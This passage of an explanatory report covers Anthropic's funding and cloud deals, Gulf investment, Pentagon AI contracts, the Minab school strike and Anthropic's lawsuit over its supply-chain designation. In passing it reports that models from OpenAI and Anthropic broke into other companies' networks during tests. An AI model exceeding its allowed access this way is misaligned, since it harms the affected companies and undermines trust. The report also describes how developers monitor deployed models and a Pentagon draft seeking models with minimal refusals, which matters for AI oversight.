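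Neither the board nor the Trust has a precise test for judging a partner. Anthropic's legal purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. According to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway in measuring its success. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic publishes an annual assessment, which is more than Delaware law requires. In its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company grades itself against five goals it chose, and the Trust adds a closing commentary.

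### Amazon and Google

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. It has since raised its commitment to up to $33 billion, part of which depends on milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue, Rijo reports. It also agreed to buy about $10 billion of non-voting shares alongside the public offering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

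The offering closed on 20 November 2026. The public sale brought Anthropic about $91.6 billion, and seven companies bought another $26.0 billion of Class N shares, according to Anthropic (2026). The seven were Google, Microsoft, the chip designers AMD, Broadcom and NVIDIA, the memory maker Micron, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. All of them sell things Anthropic needs to train or run its models.

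Shortly before the offering, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of its stock and Google 13.7%. Each stake would be worth around $200 billion at the offering price. Rijo reports that Amazon had agreed to cap its stake at 12%, which conflicts with the projection unless the cap excludes some kinds of shares. Google's contract also limits its stake. If a purchase would take Google over an ownership threshold, it lends Anthropic the remaining money instead of buying shares.

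*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has in turn promised to spend at least $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, $110.0 billion on Amazon's and $44.9 billion on Microsoft's, and owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity. The minimum it owes Amazon is more than three times the most that Amazon has promised to invest in it. Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent on chips. The debt normally carries 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to what it owes instead of paying in cash.

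The cloud companies also sell Anthropic's products through their marketplaces, which bill customers and pass the money on to Anthropic after taking a fee. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue came through these marketplaces in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

Amazon and Google have a great deal of influence over Anthropic, even though they lack the votes an ordinary stockholder could use to elect directors or block a merger. Either could cause Anthropic problems by delivering capacity late or promoting a rival's models. Google's revenue condition is more worrying for the mission. Every customer that Anthropic refuses on principle lowers its revenue, and if it misses the targets it could lose investment as well as sales. Outsiders cannot judge how likely that is, because Anthropic has blacked out the targets.

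### What the partners learn and outsiders can check

The New York Times reported in March 2025, based on court filings, that Google had neither a seat on Anthropic's board nor an observer at its meetings. Google can still learn a lot about Anthropic as its cloud provider. A cloud company knows how much computing a customer orders, and if it handles billing, it also knows who buys the customer's models and how much they spend. This matters because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build models that compete with Claude. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that they "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

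Anthropic disclosed some of these contracts as part of its share offering, including an investors' rights agreement and five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. It withheld chip prices, the capacity units that trigger Amazon's payments, and Google's revenue targets. US securities rules allow a company to omit details that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors, but those details may still matter to someone assessing how much pressure a partner can apply.

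Comparing both sides' filings is of limited help. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, only four of which both parties named. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but only Akamai names the deal. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes also differ by $15.7 billion.

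### The Gulf memo

Anthropic's position on Gulf money has shifted. In 2024 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its roughly 8% stake in Anthropic. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer on national security grounds. A company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, bought about $500 million of the shares.

In July 2025 Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message and published extracts in *Leaked Memo* (2025). His main argument was that the Middle East had $100 billion or more in available capital, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without it. Rivals were already taking the money, and some were prepared to put their largest training runs in the region.

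Amodei also acknowledged that the investment would probably enrich dictators, which he called "a real downside", and that investors who might join a future funding round would have some "soft power" over the company even without formal rights. He proposed seeing how much Anthropic could raise in purely financial investment and refusing if the investors asked for anything more. He still opposed large data centres in the Gulf, because he thought authoritarian governments could use control of the AI supply chain to gain military power or leverage over democracies.

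The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025. In February 2026 it took part in a $30 billion round that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped lead. Anthropic named both investors but did not announce how much each invested or whether either received special rights to information. Since the offering, the founders have held 50.1% of the votes, so a Gulf fund could not win an ordinary stockholder vote against them.

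MGX is hard to describe as a purely financial investor because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. He could raise a government request with Anthropic even if he owned no voting shares.

### Customers under Chinese control

Anthropic already barred customers in China, Russia and some other countries, but subsidiaries of companies based there could still sign up if they were incorporated elsewhere. In September 2025 it closed that gap with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*. The rule excludes any organisation subject to control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such regions. For example, a Singapore firm cannot use Claude if a Chinese company owns 60% of it, but it usually can if the Chinese stake is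 30%, unless the investor controls it in some other way.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rule. Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and the company's foreign subsidiaries may come under the same pressure. Customers could also use Claude to build tools for hostile militaries, or train competing models on its outputs. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

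Anthropic decides for itself whether a customer falls under the rule. It may struggle to trace a customer's ownership through a chain of holding companies, especially when the customer buys through a cloud marketplace that handles the account. Anthropic did not set up an outside appeal or audit, so a customer it excludes by mistake has to persuade Anthropic to reverse the decision.

### One principle or two

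Both decisions could follow from the principle that authoritarian governments should not get control of powerful AI, but that Anthropic may take their money if it gives them no control. An investor receives a share of the profits, while a customer gets access to the model and can learn from its answers or use it against someone. On this view, Anthropic can consistently accept a Qatari fund as a minority stockholder and reject a Chinese-owned software company as a customer.

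The principle works less well for customers from the Gulf. Anthropic lists the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia as supported countries, so a company wholly owned by the Abu Dhabi government can buy access to Claude. That government could presumably demand data from its own company as easily as the Chinese government could from a Chinese one. The two cases differ in each country's relationship with the United States. China is a strategic rival with its own AI developers, while the Gulf monarchies are American security partners that depend on American chips. This relationship is a reasonable basis for a security rule, but it has little to do with whether a government is democratic.

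Amodei expected critics to accuse him of hypocrisy. He argued in the memo that a company can consistently call for a ban on a practice and then reluctantly follow if the ban fails and everyone else goes ahead. This is a fair reply to the charge of inconsistency, but the same argument would justify building data centres in the Gulf once enough of Anthropic's rivals had done so. The memo's only safeguard against that is Amodei's promise to "hold firm", which he admitted future funding might make harder to keep.

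### OpenAI in Abu Dhabi

OpenAI had already taken investment from MGX in 2024, and in May 2025 it announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster of AI computers in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. G42, an Emirati technology company that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, would build the site, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

The site was the first project of OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help governments build what the company calls democratic AI. OpenAI said this means, among other things, that people should be free to choose how they use AI, governments should not use it to amass control, and companies should compete in a free market. It presented the programme as an alternative to authoritarian AI.

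The UAE has hereditary rulers and bans political parties. OpenAI's criterion does not strictly exclude it, because the criterion covers how people build and use AI, not how a partner country chooses its government. OpenAI can also argue that a Gulf state without American technology would turn to China. But OpenAI would struggle to find out whether the Emirati government was using AI to amass control, and its announcements did not say who would judge this.

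The US government provided the outside check on the project, because G42 needed its permission to import advanced chips. OpenAI said it had developed the project in coordination with the US government. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Those requirements address the theft or diversion of chips and do not concern democratic values.

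OpenAI's arrangement creates the greater security risk of the two. Anthropic's Gulf investors can threaten to withhold money, but a government with a data centre on its territory can cut the power, seize the hardware or pressure the staff. If the site holds model weights, the government can also try to copy them.

### What competition authorities found

Competition authorities have asked whether the cloud companies gained too much power over developers. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships. FTC staff published a report on them a year later.

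Besides the cloud companies' access to developers' sensitive information, the FTC staff's main concerns were that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled engineers, and could make it more expensive for a developer to switch clouds. A developer that has written its software for Amazon's own chips, for instance, would need time and money to move it elsewhere. The staff did not accuse any company of breaking the law. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman days later, dissented from part of the report.

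The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered the narrower question of whether each deal counted as a merger that it could investigate. In September 2024 it decided that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify, because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and the two companies' combined share of any relevant market was too small. In November it cleared Google's partnership because Google had not acquired "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control under British merger law. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft did have material influence over OpenAI, but closed the case because Microsoft had held that influence since 2019 and had not gained actual control.

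The US Justice Department proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, after a court ruled that Google had illegally monopolised internet search. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt its ability to raise money. In March 2025 the department dropped the proposal and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

These reviews covered much smaller deals than those now in force. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the turnover test that ended the CMA's Amazon case would probably no longer exempt a new deal from review. The CMA would still have to show that Amazon had gained influence over Anthropic's policy. Non-voting shares make that harder to prove, even though Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion in cloud fees.

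## What four AI developers agreed to share with the Pentagon

The Pentagon's contracts with AI developers are small compared with the cloud deals. In the summer of 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Besides selling software, the developers promised to advise the military on its AI strategy and warn it about the dangers of future models. In return, the military could brief them on its missions.

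The terms became public after The Intercept, an investigative news site, sued under the Freedom of Information Act. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped with the lawsuit. The government handed over some 400 pages of contract paperwork but blacked out many passages. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026, gives the fullest account of the terms. The Intercept discloses that it is also suing OpenAI over copyright.

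### The 2025 prototype agreements

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced the four awards together on 14 July. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) had covered OpenAI's contract a month earlier.

Each developer was to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The work ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and the Pentagon particularly wanted agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. Under the contracts, the Pentagon and each developer would refine models together for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

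The $200 million was a ceiling, and the Pentagon committed far less at the start. GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* puts the first commitment to OpenAI at $1.9 million. The procurement database HigherGov lists a potential value of $1,999,999 for the same agreement, with an end date of June 2027. Outsiders cannot easily find out how much the Pentagon has spent since. It used "other transaction agreements" with at least OpenAI and Anthropic. These contracts fall outside the normal federal purchasing rules and, according to Poulson, are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending website.

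The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) described the four chosen companies as leaders in advanced AI but named no safety standard they had to meet. DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site, asked whether and how the office had vetted the four models before awarding the contracts, and did not get a full answer. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than these contracts allowed. She also noted that the Pentagon had recently cut its operational testing office in half.

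### What each side tells the other

All four agreements include an "information sharing" provision that works in both directions:

| Subject | The developers provide | The Pentagon may provide |
|---|---|---|
| Current models | Access to their best language models, with briefings on performance and case studies | Benchmark datasets, which measure how well a model does military tasks |
| Future models | Projections of how frontier AI will develop and where the military could apply it | Its plans and strategies for adopting AI |
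| Dangers | Risk forecasts, and exercises in imagining threats that their own models could create | Briefings on military missions and threats |
| Use | Feedback on strategy, training, and tabletop exercises that simulate real situations | Details of operational problems that AI might solve |

If the Pentagon wanted a model that could sort intelligence reports by urgency, it could give a developer reports that analysts have already sorted. The developer could use these to find the model's mistakes and correct them in the next version. It would learn what a very large customer needs, while the Pentagon would find out what the next model can do before having to plan around it.

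Some of this information could also affect the developers' other customers. Under the contracts, briefings on missions and threats can "inform development / release of technologies", wording that isn't limited to military products. A developer might delay a public model because of a classified briefing, and the public would not know why.

Google has additional duties, including briefing the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and leading seminars on "responsible AI". The Pentagon later added more deliverables to the agreements, but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

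Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the contracts cast doubt on the limits developers say they set. She observed that Anthropic and OpenAI both oppose certain autonomous weapons but had signed contracts that mention autonomous systems. This doesn't prove a contradiction, since the term could also describe a drone that navigates by itself but cannot fire. It does show that the companies had agreed to work close to the uses they said they would refuse.

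### OpenAI's amendment of February 2026

The first agreements led to further talks about running the models on classified networks. Anthropic would not sign without a ban on using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI signed its own amendment, a deal Altman called "definitely rushed", on 27 February 2026.

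Under the amendment, OpenAI engineers work inside the military to help government staff install and use the company's system. They can serve in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, which run military operations. A section headed "System Oversight" is entirely blacked out. The Google and xAI documents that The Intercept has received contain no such section, but the publication was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, which may have one.

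OpenAI has published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which sets out three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. The contract language is looser, allowing "all lawful purposes" with listed exceptions, most of which depend on what existing law or policy requires.

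For example, the contract prohibits the military from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no law, regulation, or policy requires human control of a particular weapon, the prohibition does not apply. The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves much open to interpretation. Democratic senator Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in warfare.

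The Pentagon could also change its policy. OpenAI says a later change could not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing. The published text best supports this claim for the weapons directive, which it cites by date. The condition about human control has no date, and OpenAI has not published the rest of the contract.

On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger language that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government buys from companies, such as phone location records. The language covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so it does not rule out an agency collecting Americans' messages while monitoring a foreigner who writes to them. Warren asked the Pentagon whether its AI contracts allow this incidental collection.

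The deal also excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency. OpenAI wrote that serving them would require a new agreement. But Altman said, in Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026), that it would take "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract, which sounds easier to obtain.

OpenAI relies on technical controls as well as the contract. It runs the models in the cloud with its own "safety stack", including programs (classifiers) that detect prohibited uses. It keeps "full discretion" over these safeguards, has safety researchers with security clearances "in the loop", and can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it. OpenAI argues that running the models in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model running on the weapon itself.

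A cloud model can still help people choose targets. In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI says it does not categorically exclude targeting, but that systems that automate much of the process need "heightened scrutiny". OpenAI's terms banned all "military and warfare" use until about two years before The Intercept's report.

### The disputed draft on refusals

One of the released documents contained a promise to supply "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the final contract included this promise. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes how the government's account changed.

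The document was version P00003 of the agreement. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days later said the document was not the final text.

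OpenAI says it never agreed to the wording, which the Pentagon proposed and then agreed to remove after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. His denial is narrower than OpenAI's, because it would still be true if an earlier version of a contract, since replaced, had included the phrase.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, because an official could easily have released the wrong file. But when The Intercept asked for the signed text, neither side provided it. The amendment of 27 February does not settle the matter either, because the government blacked out everything under the same heading about testing and refining "Mission Models".

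Even as a draft, the document is evidence of what the Pentagon wanted. Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means little or no safeguards. A more ordinary reason to ask for fewer refusals is that government specialists legitimately need to ask questions that a public chatbot should not answer. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The harder issue is which refusals remain, and the draft does not list any.

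### Eight agreements for classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced that its classified networks would run AI from eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. The U.S. Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* states the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use" but does not give any contract terms. The networks are at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's security grades for secret and top secret data in the cloud. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight already had permission to operate there (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*).

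OpenAI said its agreement was the one it had announced in early March, according to SecurityWeek's *US Military Reaches Deals With 7 Tech Companies to Use Their AI*. An anonymous source told the Associated Press that another company's agreement, which the source did not attribute to a named company, calls for respect for civil liberties and for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Top AI companies agree to work with Pentagon on secret data* (2026) reports that The Washington Post saw part of an agreement with similar promises that the Pentagon would follow its existing policy on human oversight of weapons and the laws on domestic surveillance.

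More is known about Google's terms. A source confirmed to Axios that the contract allows "all lawful use", according to *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The article also cites a report by The Information that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it controls its own. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* adds that Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

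Google says it still holds that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the language in Google's contract "aspirational" and said it has no legal force. More than 600 Google employees signed a protest letter.

The Pentagon seems to have chosen partners mainly for their willingness to accept its terms. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in May that depending on a single supplier was irresponsible, and that the department had sought others after one partner "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted".

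In at least one case, it is harder to see technical merit as a reason for the Pentagon's choice. Reflection had not publicly released a model when it got its agreement. In a letter dated 6 July, two months after the announcement, Warren asked why the Pentagon had picked it. She also asked for the full contracts and asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, because the Pentagon had not given Congress the details.

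### What a developer can see and enforce after delivery

The military's promise to obey existing law gives a developer little extra power unless the developer can find out when the military breaks it. The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic's lawsuit over its designation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026) describes how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Much of the description comes from Anthropic, but the government did not dispute it.

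Once Anthropic has supplied a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, the company cannot view the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but the program cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. To update a model, Anthropic has to train and supply a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it.

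Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court found that these restrictions were "a purely contractual limit". If an official had used Claude to sort through Americans' private messages, the model might have refused because of its training, but Anthropic would have received no alert and could have acted only if someone had told it.

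Even asking how the military uses its technology can be risky for a developer, and other developers may conclude from Anthropic's case that it is safer not to ask. In the memo that justified the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active operations. He later said in a declaration that an Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor. The record does not show what concerned the executive, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

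OpenAI says its cloud arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its red lines. That would improve on Anthropic's position if the classifiers can send results to OpenAI from a classified network and the engineers may pass on what they learn. The published terms cover neither point. OpenAI accepts in its principles that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings, and it does not consider itself the right institution to oversee how governments use AI.

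### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a missile strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children, according to Amnesty International. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir that runs Claude alongside other AI tools. Maven generates possible targets, ranks them and helps match weapons to them.

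Amodei told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what role Claude had played ("We don't know exactly how these models were used"), but he believed that the military had followed Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that he could not know whether the military had followed this principle without knowing how Claude was used. The objection is right unless the Pentagon had given him assurances that he did not mention.

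In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were pressing the Pentagon to publish its inquiry. The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. EconoTimes also relays Bloomberg's report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. This does not establish that Claude produced the recommendation, because Maven uses other tools too.

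Bloomberg's sources blamed a combination of failures, including outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan (2026) summarises their account in a partisan newsletter, but the headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, names only AI as a cause.

Better visibility might not have revealed any breach of Anthropic's policy. The policy prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, and a system that suggests targets for an officer to approve is not fully autonomous, however little time the officer has. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many people presumably worked in parallel, so this average does not measure how long anyone spent on each target. But Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, has warned that adding Claude to the system could dilute human judgement.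 OpenAI's published limits would probably have allowed the same use.

### Advice from the seller

Under the 2025 contracts, developers also advise the Pentagon on the risks of their own products. Khlaaf calls this a conflict of interest and, because the decisions can be a matter of life and death, a "subversion of democratic processes". She told The Intercept that developers' forecasts have offered little evidence and favoured risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. Military leaders who believe in such a race have a reason to buy more AI. Khlaaf also doubts the developers' competence, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently broken into other companies' networks during tests.

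The contracts' stated justification for the arrangement is that developers have a "clear vision" of what is coming and can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". Developers do know things that nobody else can, because they test a model for months before release and see how it fails, while independent evaluators need the developer's permission to study an unreleased model. In a January 2026 email to the Pentagon, Amodei similarly wrote that Anthropic's proposed limits came from knowing its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

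That email is also evidence that developers sometimes give advice that could hurt their sales. Anthropic told the Pentagon, a major customer, that its own product was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The warning may have helped Anthropic's reputation for safety, but it put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk. The Pentagon's response gives other developers a reason to word their warnings more gently.

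Khlaaf's objection carries more weight when the Pentagon cannot check a developer's advice. If a developer reports that its model confuses ambulances with military trucks, the Pentagon can test the model on its own images. It cannot do the same with a forecast of what China will build in three years or a recommendation to adopt AI faster, and those are the subjects on which a supplier has the most to gain. Developers provide all of these under the contracts, and the Pentagon now has fewer testers to tell good advice from bad.

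Outside experts could help if they saw the forecasts, but the briefings may be classified and the companies treat much of the rest as confidential. In George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at the university, describes the wider practice as "regulation by contract," in which the Pentagon and its suppliers increasingly set the rules for military AI between themselves, instead of Congress setting them by law.

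## Anthropic's refusal of unrestricted military use, and the court rulings

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using them, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. A judge in California struck down one of the designations in August. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, by two votes to one.

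The August order by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California is the fullest public account of the dispute. Lin ruled without a trial because both sides agreed on the important facts.

### Two years under Anthropic's terms

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. For two years the Pentagon did not treat Anthropic's bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans as a security problem. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, approved Claude for sensitive unclassified work. The Pentagon signed its prototype contract with Anthropic in July, and in August Anthropic agreed to supply all three branches of government.

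The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two restrictions. Dario Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December until 4 March.

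According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him on 4 December, at the start of these talks, that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to either limit. Michael later cited this as evidence that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin saw the statement as an offer to bend the policy, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond the policy.

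On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language. The order appeared in a memorandum section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". After that, Michael could not grant Anthropic an exception without disobeying Hegseth.

### Why Anthropic kept two limits

Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous warfare mainly on technical grounds. It considered Claude too unreliable for a task in which a mistake could have grave consequences.

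Anthropic objected to mass surveillance partly because, it argued, AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, if the law lets an official read one person's public posts, it might also let a model read everyone's and build a profile of each person. Anthropic also warned that Claude could collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

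A more reliable model could resolve the first objection, but the second would remain until Congress changed the law. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so the Pentagon had some reason to doubt that better test results would ever end the dispute.

Amodei made the same argument publicly. In a January essay, he called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments. He discussed the subject with The New York Times on 12 February. By then, newspapers were reporting on the negotiations.

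### The ultimatum and the designations

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, later described the meeting in a declaration that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure.

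He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

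At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Under that rule, a company that sold boots to the army and used Claude to answer customers' emails would have had to give up one or the other.

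Agencies acted within hours or days. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

The Pentagon prepared the legal paperwork afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo on 2 March, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

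### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two procurement laws that let the government exclude a technology supplier. Both require him to conclude in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. They differ in ways that mattered in court:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
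| Who may use it | The defence secretary | The head of an agency |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that source might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage an information technology product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Advance notice to the supplier | Not among the steps the law requires | Required, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
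| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

The last row shows why Anthropic went to two courts. Congress allows only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review action under § 4713, so Anthropic filed a petition there on 9 March, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare. The same day, it sued in California over the § 3252 designation and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online.

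On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military gets AI during a war. As a result, according to the government technology site MeriTalk, defence contractors still could not use Anthropic's models on Pentagon contracts.

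### Lin's ruling for Anthropic

On 27 August Lin made her decision final. She began with the First Amendment, which protects speech against government retaliation. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response.

Lin readily found that the first two were met. Anthropic had spoken about how far the government should use AI in war and surveillance, which is a matter of public concern even when it comes up in a contract negotiation. The government did not dispute that its measures would discourage others.

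She relied on the government's own words for the third. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memo that the company had become a greater risk partly because it was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin found that it had not proved this. The restrictions had been in place for two years, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the newspapers. The government had also told her that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said, and she concluded that accepting the terms would not have protected the company. That conclusion is less convincing, because Hegseth had offered in his ultimatum not to take those steps if Anthropic accepted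 the terms.

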